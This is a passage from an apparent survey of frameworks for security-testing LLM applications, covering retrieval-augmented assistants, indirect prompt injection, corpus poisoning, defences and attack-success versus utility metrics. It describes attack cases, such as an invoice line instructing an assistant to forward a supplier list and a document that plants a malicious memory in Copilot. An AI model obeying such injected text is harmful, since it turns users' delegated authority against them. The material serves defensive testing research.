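# Configurable frameworks for security testing of LLM applications

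## LLM applications, attacks on them, and the parts of a security test

An LLM application is a program that connects a large language model (LLM) to data sources, tools or other software. Examples include customer-service assistants, email clients that summarise an inbox and coding agents. The rest of the program determines what text the model receives and what happens to the text it produces. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, retrieval components, memory stores, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators among the parts of such a system. They point out that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A security test of the model alone would miss that difference.

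Evaluation frameworks are software for building and running security tests from interchangeable parts. A configurable framework lets a tester replace one part of the application, such as the component that searches documents, and rerun the same attacks. The tester needs some knowledge of what the parts do, and at which of them an attack can fail, to interpret the results.

### How an assistant answers a question from documents

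A company might give its staff an assistant that answers questions about internal documents, such as travel rules, leave policies, supplier lists and meeting minutes. Suppose an employee asks for the nightly hotel limit in Paris. The company's travel rules were not in the model's training data, so the assistant first retrieves relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu et al., 2026) divides the process into building a database, retrieving from it and generating an answer.

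Before anyone asks a question, the software splits every document into chunks. Large chunks surround the hotel rule with irrelevant text, while small ones can separate the figure from the city it applies to. Neighbouring chunks usually overlap so that a cut through the rule does not destroy it. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) gives a default chunk size of 1,000 with an overlap of 200 characters.

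The system then indexes the chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A vector database stores the vectors. Older lexical methods such as BM25 index the words themselves, and may miss the rule if the employee writes "hotel limit" where the document has "accommodation ceiling". Some systems combine both methods.

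When the question arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector as well and scores every chunk against it:

score(question, chunk) = similarity(vector of question, vector of chunk)

The similarity is typically the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or their inner product. The retriever returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores, where *k* is a setting. An optional re-ranking step then reorders the candidates with a slower, more accurate model before the final selection.

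Finally, the assistant copies the surviving chunks and the question into a prompt template, and the model writes the answer. In some variants, the model drafts an answer from the first chunk and revises it with each later one, or answers from every chunk separately and merges the results. A planted passage that dominates the answer in one of these arrangements may have little influence in another.

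So far the assistant can only produce text. Suppose the company now lets it read and send email, edit calendars and file expense claims. This makes it an agent. The model names a tool and supplies the arguments, the surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, with retrieval as an optional step. It classes prompts from the developer and the user as trusted and tool results as untrusted. Retrieved documents fall in between, because most studies assume a clean collection but some do not. However, all of these inputs share a single context. Markers show where each begins, but nothing in the model enforces a difference in privilege.

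### Two attacks and where they enter

Indirect prompt injection exploits this lack of separation. The attacker places instructions in content that the application will read, such as a web page or an email, and doesn't need to address the assistant directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and distinguished passive delivery, in which a search retrieves the planted text, from active delivery, such as emailing it to the victim.

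Both routes exist in the example. A supplier's invoice might contain a line instructing the assistant to forward the supplier list to an outside address. If someone files the invoice in the document collection, the line has to stay intact when the document is split, rank highly for some employee's question and then influence the model. If the assistant opens the same invoice as an email attachment, the text arrives as a tool result without going through the retriever. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe the danger as a confused deputy, because the employee has delegated authority to the assistant and the attacker's text causes the assistant to use that authority for the attacker's purpose.

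Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) write in *The Devil is in the Context* that indirect prompt injection is widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents. In one case they describe, a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to summarize an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein that contained an injection. Copilot produced the summary and asked whether it had helped. The user's reply, whether positive or negative, caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in memory, which affected later conversations. Chang and colleagues also show that the injected text alone does not determine whether something is an attack. For example, "Send the completed report to the address below" is only content when the user wants a summary of the document, but it is a legitimate command when the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A test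 case therefore has to specify the user's task and the system's policies as well as the injected text.

In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds false or manipulative documents to the document collection, for example a page giving the Paris hotel limit as three times its real value. A poisoned document can carry an injection, but it need not contain any instruction. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) states that the attack succeeds only if the retriever selects the planted text for the target question and the text leads the model to the attacker's answer. These two conditions can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question would rank very well but leave the model's answer unchanged.

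Researchers have counted success at different points along this path. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term corpus poisoning, counts an attack as successful when at least one planted passage appears among the top *k* results. Zou and colleagues require the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose the false hotel page reaches the top *k* results for 80 of 100 target questions, and the assistant gives the attacker's answer to 40 of those. The attack success rate is 80% under the rule of Zhong and colleagues and 40% under that of Zou and colleagues.

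### Where defences act

A defence module is a replaceable component meant to detect, remove or withstand an attack, and it can be placed at several points in the assistant. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences against prompt injection, of which 11 filter text, 7 alter the prompt, 7 work on the model itself, and 16 constrain what the agent does.

Filters use a small classifier or a second LLM to check retrieved text and tool results for instructions. If they find any, they delete the suspicious part or stop the agent. Filters risk false alarms because company documents contain many legitimate instructions, such as "send the completed form to payroll".

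Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes spotlighting with delimiters, which encloses tool results in special marks and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved material. Both methods depend on the model following the prompt.

Developers can also train the model to favour the user's instructions over instructions found in data, as SecAlign does. A few model-level methods leave the weights unchanged and look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity.

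Limits on tools take effect even if the model has accepted the injected instruction. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple tool filter in *AgentDojo*, a widely used test environment for agents. With this filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data. An assistant answering the hotel question would select only document search, so it could not follow an injected instruction to send email. The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. It cannot help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases.

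A defence's score therefore depends on which attack the tester pairs it with. A good score against injected email commands is little evidence that a defence would stop the false hotel page, because the page contains no instruction for a filter to find and requires only the search that the employee's question already needs. A good score against a fixed set of attacks is also little evidence that a defence would stop an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack in response to the defence.

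### Attack success and utility

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved, under a stated rule for attempts and scoring. The judge may be a program, a model or a person, and can be wrong. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the application completes. Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures:

- Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present.
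- Utility under attack is the fraction of security cases, each a pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal, in which the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effect.
- Targeted ASR is the fraction of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

An example with invented figures shows why ASR needs the other two. A tester asks the staff assistant 100 questions, first with clean documents and then with one attack planted for each question.

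| Version of the assistant | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers under attack, no side effect | Successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 70 | 20 | 20% |
| Imperfect filter | 86 | 80 | 5 | 5% |
| Refuses every question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An assistant that refuses every request is useless, but it ranks best on attack success rate (ASR) alone. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), for instance, counts a safe refusal as a failed attack.

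Real defences come close to the bottom row. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro from below 10% to 0.0%, but utility without attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A guard tested in *CT0* (2026) cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed benign tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. False alarms are one cause of such losses, so *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measures a detector's effect on utility by its false positive rate, the probability that it flags clean data as contaminated. Defences that block the same share of attacks can also differ in utility. Chang and colleagues tested two filters that both let through 7.5% of attacks, but under attack the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with one filter and 40% with the other.

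A model's incompetence can also lower ASR. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. That relation no longer holds generally. In tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna completed all 40 selected user tasks under attack and carried out none of the original injections.

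Any report of utility under attack needs to define the term, because papers measure it differently. Debenedetti and colleagues don't count a case as a success if it has adversarial side effects, whereas *Indirect Prompt Injections* counts every user task solved while injected content is present. An assistant that gives the right hotel limit but also leaks the supplier list passes only under the second definition.

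### Model, agent program, benchmark, harness and framework

Testing terms are also easily confused. In the example, the model is the LLM alone. The agent program, or scaffold, is the software around it: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the loop that executes tool calls. The 100 questions, the planted attacks and the scoring rules form a benchmark. The harness is the code that runs each case from input to score. A framework is the wider software that a tester uses to assemble such runs from replaceable models, retrievers, attacks and defences.

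One project can be several of these at once. Debenedetti and colleagues call AgentDojo both a framework and a benchmark, with some justification. It accepts new tasks, attacks and defences, and its first version came with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. The results in two papers that use AgentDojo may therefore come from different cases.

The most confusing term is "harness." Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs tests and grades the results, from the agent harness, which enables a model to act as an agent. Many writers just say "harness." Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that these terms have no universally accepted definitions, and that product documentation often uses "harness" for everything except the model. A report that "changing the harness" raised ASR could therefore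 describe a change to the product or to the test. From here on, "harness" means only the evaluation software, and "agent program" means the software around the model.

The distinction matters when interpreting any single result. Chang and colleagues rewrote the attacks in their 40 cases so that each took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic and altered content without changing which tools the agent used. ASR against the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence, rose from 0% to 17.5%. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), trials of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default system prompt gave an ASR of zero, but the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The experiments therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. Whether the zero shows that the agent resists attacks or only that it puts off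 actions depends partly on which prompt the deployed application would use.

An ASR of 20% for the staff assistant raises the same difficulty, because we can't tell from the figure alone how much of it is due to the application and how much to the test. It could reflect a weakness in the assistant's retriever, model or tool permissions, but it could equally reflect the tester's choice of attacks, documents, system prompt or scoring rule. Another tester might have obtained 5% or 50% from the same assistant.

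## What makes a framework configurable

A framework is configurable to the extent that a tester can change a chosen part of a test, hold the others fixed and rerun the same cases without rewriting the harness. Testers need this to find out which parts of the test contribute to an attack success rate (ASR). If the ASR falls from 20% to 4% when only the retriever changes, the choice of retriever accounts for most of the successful attacks. A framework may be configurable in some parts but not others. It may accept almost any model, for instance, but offer no way to change how the application splits its documents.

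### Settings, components and connections

The simplest change is to a setting, a value inside a component that stays in place. The staff assistant's retriever might return ten chunks instead of five, or a filter might raise the alarm at a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The framework only has to expose the value. Even a minor setting can change the result substantially. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with a planted message that addressed the model and the user directly. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases when the message said only "the user", and in 23.2% when it gave the wrong name. A tester who left the wrong name in the template would have measured about half the ASR for the same application.

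Replacing a component is harder, because the new one has to have the same interface as the old one. An interface is an agreed form for what a component receives and returns. For example, a retriever's interface might specify that it receives a question and a number *k* and returns *k* passages. Keyword search and embedding search can both do this, so the rest of the code doesn't depend on which one the tester has installed.

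A tester can also keep every component and change how they are connected. For example, the assistant could filter passages before or after re-ranking them, and it could search once or let the model search again after reading the first results. These tests require a framework that lets the tester specify the order of steps. If the harness fixes that order, the tester can swap every component but cannot test whether the filter is in the right place.

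### What is under test and what does the measuring

The model, retriever, defence and agent program are part of the application, while the attack, test data and judge are part of the measurement. If the attack success rate (ASR) drops after a change of defence, the application may have become safer, but a change of judge can lower the ASR without changing how vulnerable the application is. The document collection is harder to classify because it is part of the company's application in daily use, but in a test it is also data that the tester supplies and the attacker may have altered.

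Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write each experiment as a tuple, an ordered list with one position for each part:

⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

M is the target model, A the attack, D the defence, S the set of samples and J the judge. Their platform, PromptSecurity, tests jailbreaks, which are prompts intended to make a model break its own safety rules, but the notation works for injections too. The defence wraps the model, so the attack meets the two as a single endpoint, written D∘M. The result is then

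ASR(M, A, D, S, J) = (samples in S on which J finds that A succeeded against D∘M) / (all samples in S)

For the staff assistant, M could be a particular version of a model at temperature 0, and A could be a line in a supplier's invoice that requests the supplier list. D could be a filter with a threshold of 0.8, S could be a set of 100 employee requests, and J could be a program that checks whether the list went to an outside address. Hong and colleagues write that "changing any element changes the security question," so an ASR of 20% would describe only that combination.

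Each position holds a component together with its settings, called a configured instance. Two papers may use the same attack with different numbers of attempts or different helper models to rewrite its prompts. Hong and colleagues regard two results as directly comparable only when both the components and the relevant settings match.

The tuple has no position for a retriever or an agent program, and PromptSecurity supports only single-turn interactions with the target model. To describe the staff assistant this way, a tester could run the retrieval beforehand and store the passages with each question in S, but then every planted passage in the sample reaches the model, and changing the retriever has no effect. The tester could instead treat the whole assistant as M. The retriever then affects the result, but the tester can't vary it separately. A complete configuration of an LLM application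 therefore needs entries for the model, retriever, agent program, defence, attack, data and judge, and for the settings of each.

### Design goals

Frameworks built on such a scheme have five goals:

- Substitution means that a tester can exchange one component for another of the same type without editing the rest.
- Isolation means that when the tester changes one thing, nothing else changes with it.
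- Extension means that other people can add attacks, defences and tasks that the framework's developers did not foresee.
- Faithful integration means that a method works inside the framework as its inventors described it.
- Repeatability means that the same configuration gives the same result again, apart from random variation of a known size.

Repeatability is partly outside the developers' control. Hong and colleagues can replay a test exactly on a locally run model if the hardware, software and random seeds stay the same. Companies can change hosted models at any time, so Hong and colleagues treat results from hosted models as measurements made on a certain date. A framework's own code also changes. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues warn that the AgentDojo package's programming interface is still under development.

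### AgentDojo: a pipeline inside a simulated workplace

AgentDojo appeared in 2024, and papers on later frameworks often contrast them with it. Its tests run in simulated environments, such as an office workspace with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Each environment's state is a collection of data objects that the agent's tools can read and change. Some of this data contains placeholders for attack text.

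To add an agent, a developer writes a query function that accepts the user's instructions, the available tools and the environment state. The function can implement any agent design, including an entirely new one. Developers can also assemble an agent from smaller elements in a pipeline. In one example from Debenedetti and colleagues, the model comes first, followed by a loop of three elements: a tool executor, an injection detector and the model again. The detector therefore examines each tool result before the model reads it. Moving the detector elsewhere in the pipeline changes how the elements are connected.

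An attack is a function that takes a user task and an attacker's goal and returns text for each placeholder. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which a helper function uses to find the placeholders the agent will encounter. If the user asks about appointments on 15 May, the attack text goes into data that the calendar tool returns rather than an unrelated file. The resulting ASR therefore mostly measures how the agent behaves after it encounters an injection, rather than how often it would encounter one in practice.

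Scoring is separate from all of this. Each user task and each attacker goal has a small program that inspects the model's output and the environment state before and after the run. The same check works for any agent because it depends on what happened to the inbox or the bank account.

Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately built AgentDojo without fixed injections in its test suite or defences in its agent, because research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, had shown that new attacks and defences keep overtaking each other. AgentDojo comes with sample attacks, and the choice among them greatly affects the success rate. Against GPT-4o, a bare "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal succeeded in under 4% of cases, while a message presented as an important note from the user succeeded in about half.

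### DoomArena: attacks added to existing environments

AgentDojo's tests are limited to tasks written for its own environments. In *DoomArena*, Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) saw this as a weakness because AI developers already use other benchmarks to measure what their agents can do. Their framework adds attacks to those benchmarks. It works with BrowserGym, a test environment for web agents, and τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop.

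The connecting piece is an attack gateway, which wraps the original environment. Such environments usually have two operations: "reset" starts a task and returns the first observation, and "step" carries out the agent's action and returns the next one. The gateway offers the same two operations, so the agent's code can stay as it is. Before the agent receives an observation, the gateway inserts the attacker's content into it.

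The tester describes the attack in a configuration with three entries:

- the attackable component, such as the user or the product catalogue
- the attack, chosen from a library
- the success filter, a check for whether the attacker achieved the goal

For the staff assistant, a tester could declare incoming email attackable and the internal document collection safe, choose the planted forwarding request as the attack, and count the attack as successful when a message containing the supplier list leaves the company. Another tester could declare the employee malicious. AgentDojo has no direct equivalent of this second test because its placeholders are all in data that tools return. DoomArena's flexibility is also limited, because someone must first write code in the gateway for each kind of component that an attacker may control.

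Being able to swap components easily doesn't guarantee that a comparison isolates the effect of one of them. Boisvert and colleagues show two configurations side by side and report that switching from a malicious user to a malicious catalogue raised ASR from 2.7% to 39.1%. However, all three configuration entries differ between the two. Their detailed results also show that the lower figure comes from 50 airline tasks and the higher one from 115 retail tasks with a different agent strategy, although the caption places both in the airline environment. Both tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The example shows that changing a few lines of configuration can produce a very different test, but we can't tell how much of the rise is due to the new threat.

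DoomArena's support for defences is narrower. It directly supports guardrails, which are models that monitor the agent's exchanges and abort the task when they detect an attack. The harness counts an aborted task as failed. In one test, GPT-4o browsed a copy of Reddit on which advertising banners contained injections. A guardrail cut the attack success rate from 80.7% to zero, but it also cut task success under attack from 11.4% to zero. A defence that deleted the banner and let the agent continue could have preserved some of that task success. Boisvert and colleagues point out that developers can build most other defences into the agent or the environment, but developers have to do that integration themselves.

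### PIArena: one sample format and one kind of output

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, put most of their effort into making defences interchangeable. They argue that many benchmarks leave defences untested because integrating them is too difficult. PIArena has four modules, for benchmarks, attacks, defences and evaluation, and every sample has the same six fields:

- the user's instruction
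- the context, meaning all the text the model should work from
- the injected task
- the expected answer to the user's task
- the expected answer to the injected task
- a category

In the hotel question, the instruction is to find the nightly limit in Paris, the context is the retrieved travel rules, and the injected task might be to recommend a particular booking site. PIArena's *CLAUDE.md*, a codebase guide for an AI coding assistant, lists the function signatures. An attack takes the context and the injected task and returns the context with the attack text inserted. A defence takes the user's instruction and the contaminated context, plus the model if it needs to query one.

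Every defence must return a response, however it works internally. A detector returns a fixed rejection message if it finds an injection, and the model's answer if it doesn't. A sanitiser removes the suspicious text, gives the rest to the model and returns the answer. A model trained to resist injections answers directly. The evaluator can therefore treat all defences alike, which allowed Geng and colleagues to run eight of them on 13 datasets. Most did well in some settings and poorly in others.

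PandaGuard, a framework for jailbreak tests, uses a different rule. According to its *panda_guard.role.defenses package*, a defence receives a list of messages and returns a modified list. That suits a filter or a reworded prompt, but it is awkward for back-translation, which needs the model's answer to reconstruct the request. PandaGuard's version of this defence has its own target model setting, which the tester must keep consistent with the model under test. A PIArena defence doesn't need this duplicate setting because it can call the model itself.

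PIArena's rejection messages don't show how confident the detector was, so a tester can't use the responses to work out how a different threshold would have changed the results. PIArena also reports no utility under attack for detectors, because a flagged request has no answer to score.

PIArena can store the texts an attack produces and reuse them, so that every defence faces identical injections. This helps isolate the effect of the defence, but it works only for attacks fixed in advance, because an adaptive attack has to query each defence separately. The effect of the dataset is harder to isolate because the software selects the evaluator by the dataset's name. Most datasets use an LLM to judge attack success, but the one for false information uses text matching, so changing the dataset may also change the evaluator.

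| Framework | Attack: receives → returns | Defence: receives → returns | Basis for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | User task and attacker's goal → a text for each placeholder | As part of the agent: instructions, tools and environment state → actions and output | Output, and environment state before and after |
| DoomArena | A call from the gateway → malicious content for the chosen component | As a guardrail: the agent's exchanges → continue or abort | A success filter for each environment |
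| PIArena | Context and injected task → contaminated context | Instruction and contaminated context → response | The response |

Developers often publish tables comparing their framework with others, and these need careful reading. Geng and colleagues class AgentDojo's attacks as static and mark it as having no evaluation of defences. Debenedetti and colleagues describe it as a dynamic framework and report testing four defences in the original paper. On attacks, both descriptions have some basis, because AgentDojo's interface accepts adaptive attacks but the supplied ones are fixed templates. Results obtained with the defaults therefore come from static attacks.

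### What an adapter drops or assumes

Published attacks and defences rarely match a framework's interface, so most need an adapter. An adapter is code that converts a component's inputs and outputs, supplies whatever the interface lacks and discards whatever the interface can't carry. The conversion may be trivial for a text filter, but other defences are harder to fit, and an adapter can change what the test measures.

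In the notation of Hong and colleagues, a defence D wraps a model M, but a defence that retrains the model replaces M with a different model, M′. A fair test would compare M with the same model after training. That isn't possible when the defence's inventors have released trained weights for one base model and the tester's application uses another, so the adapter replaces the tester's model with the inventors' trained one.

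PIArena lists one such defence, the separately fine-tuned model SecAlign++, in the same tables as its filters. For tests on AgentDojo, Geng and colleagues give GPT-4o as the underlying model, so the SecAlign++ row presumably describes a different model from the row without a defence. With SecAlign++, utility is 19% and ASR is 0%. Without a defence, utility is 52% and ASR is 42%. The lower utility may come partly from the security training and partly from a weaker base model. PromptSecurity avoids part of this problem by leaving out methods that depend on fine-tuned local helper models, so it has no results for them.

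A second difficulty arises when a defence needs information that the interface doesn't carry. Suppose a defence for the staff assistant discards any passage whose similarity score is far above the others, on the theory that a planted page copying the employee's question will score unusually high. PIArena's context field is a single piece of text with no scores. An adapter would have to divide the text back into passages, pick an embedding model and calculate new scores. These would match the real scores only if the passage boundaries and embedding model matched the original ones. In AgentDojo, a developer could write a search tool that returns scores with the passages, but the LLM would also read the scores unless another pipeline element removed them.

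Internal activations raise the same problem. Attention Tracker detects injections from attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. OpenAI doesn't give outside users access to these patterns in GPT-4o, yet Geng and colleagues report an ASR of 6% for Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the stated model. The detector must have used the attention patterns of another model. This defence is workable, but it assumes that the same text would divert both models.

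Hong and colleagues require each method to declare the model access it needs. Four of their 20 attacks and four of their nine defences run only on models with open internals. With "no attack" and "no defence" counted as options, their 11 models would give 11 × 21 × 10 = 2,310 combinations if every method ran on every model, but only 1,662 are valid. The tester can see that the other 648 are missing, which is safer than filling them with results from a stand-in.

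The hardest defences to fit into a configurable framework are those that redesign the whole agent. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a design in which a planner hands tool calls to isolated agents that report back only in symbols, so the planner never reads untrusted text. Such a defence can't be inserted between the other components, because it determines what those components are. PIArena's basic format consists of a context and a response, with no tool calls to isolate or block. Geng and colleagues discuss defences that control agents through security policies, but none of the eight defences they tested is of this type.

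A tester can put a redesigned agent behind AgentDojo's query function or wrap one in DoomArena's gateway. But a redesign makes the security mechanism's effect harder to isolate, because the new agent may also differ from the undefended one in its prompts, its loop and the number of times it calls the model, and any of these could lower the ASR. To attribute a lower ASR to the mechanism, the tester would need to compare the new agent with a version that has only that mechanism switched off.

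### Simple interfaces and faithful ones

Adapters can also alter attacks and whole benchmarks. WASP tests web agents that browse live sites over many steps. To run its 84 cases in PIArena, Geng and colleagues took only the first page containing the injection from each case and scored the model's output on that page. This measures whether the model begins to follow the attacker, but not whether the agent would have carried the attack through or recovered on a later page. PromptSecurity's "perplexity filter" departs further from its source. The original method screens incoming prompts for text to which a language model assigns low probability, whereas the platform's version scores the model's outputs. Hong and colleagues document the difference, but a reader who sees only the name in a ranking could attribute the replacement's results to the original method.

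Differences of this kind can be large even when an adapter appears to work. Developers have moved the test suite of Debenedetti and colleagues to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and published results for the same version of GPT-4o in both:

| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Original AgentDojo | Inspect version |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without attack | 69.1% | 68.8% |
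| Utility under attack | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Targeted ASR | 47.7% | 31.4% |

After the move to Inspect, utility was almost unchanged but a third of the successful attacks had disappeared, so a tester who compared only utility would have missed the difference. Inspect's own code now runs the agent and its tool calls, and the workspace suite has 14 attacker's goals instead of 6. By the published task counts, the larger workspace suite reduces the Slack suite's share of all cases from about 17% to about 11%, and the original attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack suite. The new mix of cases and the new agent loop could each explain some of the drop, but the published figures don't separate their effects. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rate hardly moved, from 7.3% to 8.5%, so no single correction would convert old results into new ones.

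Framework designers face a trade-off between how easily people can add components and how accurately the framework represents them. An interface that passes only text can accept almost any filter, detector or model with a few lines of code, but it drops scores, tool calls and intermediate steps, and so misrepresents methods that depend on them. An interface that carries an agent's full state represents those methods better, but each new component takes more work, so fewer people will add one. Optional fields can reduce this trade-off. For example, a framework could pass retrieval scores to the defences that request them, and refuse to run a defence when the scores it needs are unavailable.

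For the staff assistant, the most serious loss comes from skipping the retriever. If the test begins with a finished context that already contains the attacker's page, the framework can't measure how often the company's search would not have retrieved that page.

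## Testing a retrieval pipeline as a whole

Zhong and colleagues ran a component test of the retriever, which checks only whether a planted document ranks among the top *k* passages. Zou and colleagues tested end to end by letting the assistant finish and checking whether its answer changed. The component test takes less compute because it doesn't need a language model, and it can show which of two retrievers is easier to fool.

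If an attack works only through the planted text, its ASR is the product of two probabilities:

ASR = P(text reaches the model) × P(model gives the attacker's answer, given that the text reached it)

A component test estimates only the first probability. The second can be low even for a document that ranks first. The splitter may have separated the false hotel limit from the words that made the page rank highly, so the model receives a harmless fragment. Alternatively, the genuine travel rules may be among the other passages, and the model may use them instead or report both figures.

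The two probabilities can move in opposite directions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the PoisonedRAG attack of Zou and colleagues, which uses a helper model to write the planted texts. They measured retrieval with an F1 score, which is 1 when the retrieved passages are exactly the planted texts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the helper, the retrieval score was 0.98 and the ASR was 73%. With the stronger GPT-4.1, the retrieval score fell to 0.93 but the ASR rose to 84%. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in both cases. A test of retrieval alone would have rated the less successful attack as more dangerous. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across four retrievers. ASR did not rise steadily with the share of questions for which a planted document ranked first. Each of those figures comes from a single run,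 so small reversals could be noise.

### How Rag 'n Roll tested whole pipelines

Much of the earlier research on planted documents measured only how highly they ranked. De Stefano and colleagues built Rag 'n Roll in 2024 to find out how often a higher rank led to a changed answer. The models they tested are now old, but the design is still a clear example of an end-to-end test.

To define a typical pipeline, they searched Medium and Reddit for recommendations and chose the three toolkits that came up most often: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack. From the documentation, they worked out a shared architecture with six components, starting with downloading documents and ending with the answer. Ten parameters have alternative values, counting the retriever separately for indexing and search.

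| Parameter | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 1,000 | 400 to 1,800 |
| Overlap between chunks | 200 | 0 to 800 |
| Retriever (indexing and search) | MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model | Other embedding models, BM25, a hybrid |
| Number of passages, *k* | 6 | 1, 3, 9, 12 |
| Re-ranker | None | Three models |
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B, GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet |
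| Use of the passages | All in one prompt | Three multi-step methods |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Top-p (range of words the model may choose from) | 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The defaults are the values the documentation sets or recommends, so the baseline resembles an assistant a developer might build by following a tutorial.

The software has five modules. A dataset generator prepares questions and documents, and an attack library modifies the malicious documents to improve their ranking. A third module builds a separate document collection for each attack. A test generator pairs the questions with their expected answers, and a response analyser classifies what the assistant returns. De Stefano and colleagues ran these tests on a question-answering bot written with LangChain. They usually changed one parameter at a time, which left nearly all combinations untested.

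The 119 questions come from Natural Questions (NQ), a public collection of Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. Most of the models answered the original questions better than reworded versions, probably because they had seen the originals in training, so the tests use versions reworded by GPT-4. Each question has one Wikipedia page with the correct answer and one malicious document, also written by GPT-4, with a false answer. Another 3,000 unrelated documents fill out the collection. The analyser compares each response with lists of accepted wordings, by string matching, and assigns it to one of four classes:

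- Benign responses contain only the correct answer.
- Malicious responses contain only the attacker's answer.
- Ambiguous responses contain both.
- Inconclusive responses contain neither, for example because the model replied that it didn't know.

A simple pass-or-fail score would have had to put the ambiguous responses on one side or the other.

### What Rag 'n Roll found

With no malicious documents in the collection, the default assistant answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. When De Stefano and colleagues planted the malicious documents without changing them to improve their ranking, the share of benign answers fell to 42.9%, while 19.3% of answers were malicious and 18.5% ambiguous. On average, about two of the six passages given to the model came from the malicious document, so the false answer often reached the model without prevailing.

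Adding text to a document to improve its ranking helped less than the ranking tests by the attacks' inventors might suggest. De Stefano and colleagues put the success rate of most attacks at around 40%, or up to 60% if ambiguous answers count. Results for the default configuration varied more than that summary implies, with the share of malicious answers ranging from 18.5% to 38.7% across four published attacks. One attack did slightly worse than the unmodified document. The simplest attack, which only inserted the user's question into the document, was the most successful of the four.

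The attacks also worked better when the added text was next to the false answer, producing malicious answers in 27.4% of cases on average, compared with 18.3% when it was at the start of the document. A splitter can separate the start of a document from the false answer further down, which a ranking test on whole documents would miss.

Most of the parameters had small effects. Larger chunks and more overlap helped slightly. Embedding models did better than the word-matching retriever BM25, and OpenAI's larger embedding model gave the best balance of correct answers and resistance to attack. Two of the three re-rankers made little difference, while the third reduced attacks but also halved the number of correct answers when there was no attack. Smaller values of *k* helped the attacker, because a high-ranking malicious document made up more of what the model read. The choice of language model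 had little effect.

De Stefano and colleagues then combined the most promising values into an "optimal" configuration with larger chunks, more overlap, OpenAI's embedding model, 12 passages and GPT-4. The table below shows their results for unmodified malicious documents, converted from percentages to numbers of questions.

| Response | Default | "Optimal" |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 51 (42.9%) | 82 (68.9%) |
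| Malicious | 23 (19.3%) | 25 (21.0%) |
| Ambiguous | 22 (18.5%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Inconclusive | 23 (19.3%) | 7 (5.9%) |

The optimal configuration gave 31 more correct answers, but also two more malicious ones. De Stefano and colleagues concluded that RAG parameters are largely ineffective as a defence, which is true if only fully malicious answers count as successful attacks. If ambiguous answers also count, successful attacks fall by a third, from 45 to 30. The better count depends on the application. An employee who sees two hotel limits will probably check the travel rules, but an agent that files expense claims might just use one of the figures.

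De Stefano and colleagues chose the settings on the same 119 questions that they used to test the combination, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions. They also replaced Llama 3 8B with GPT-4 when they changed the retriever and the number of passages, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the retrieval settings and how much from a better model.

### Whether the planted text is retrieved at all

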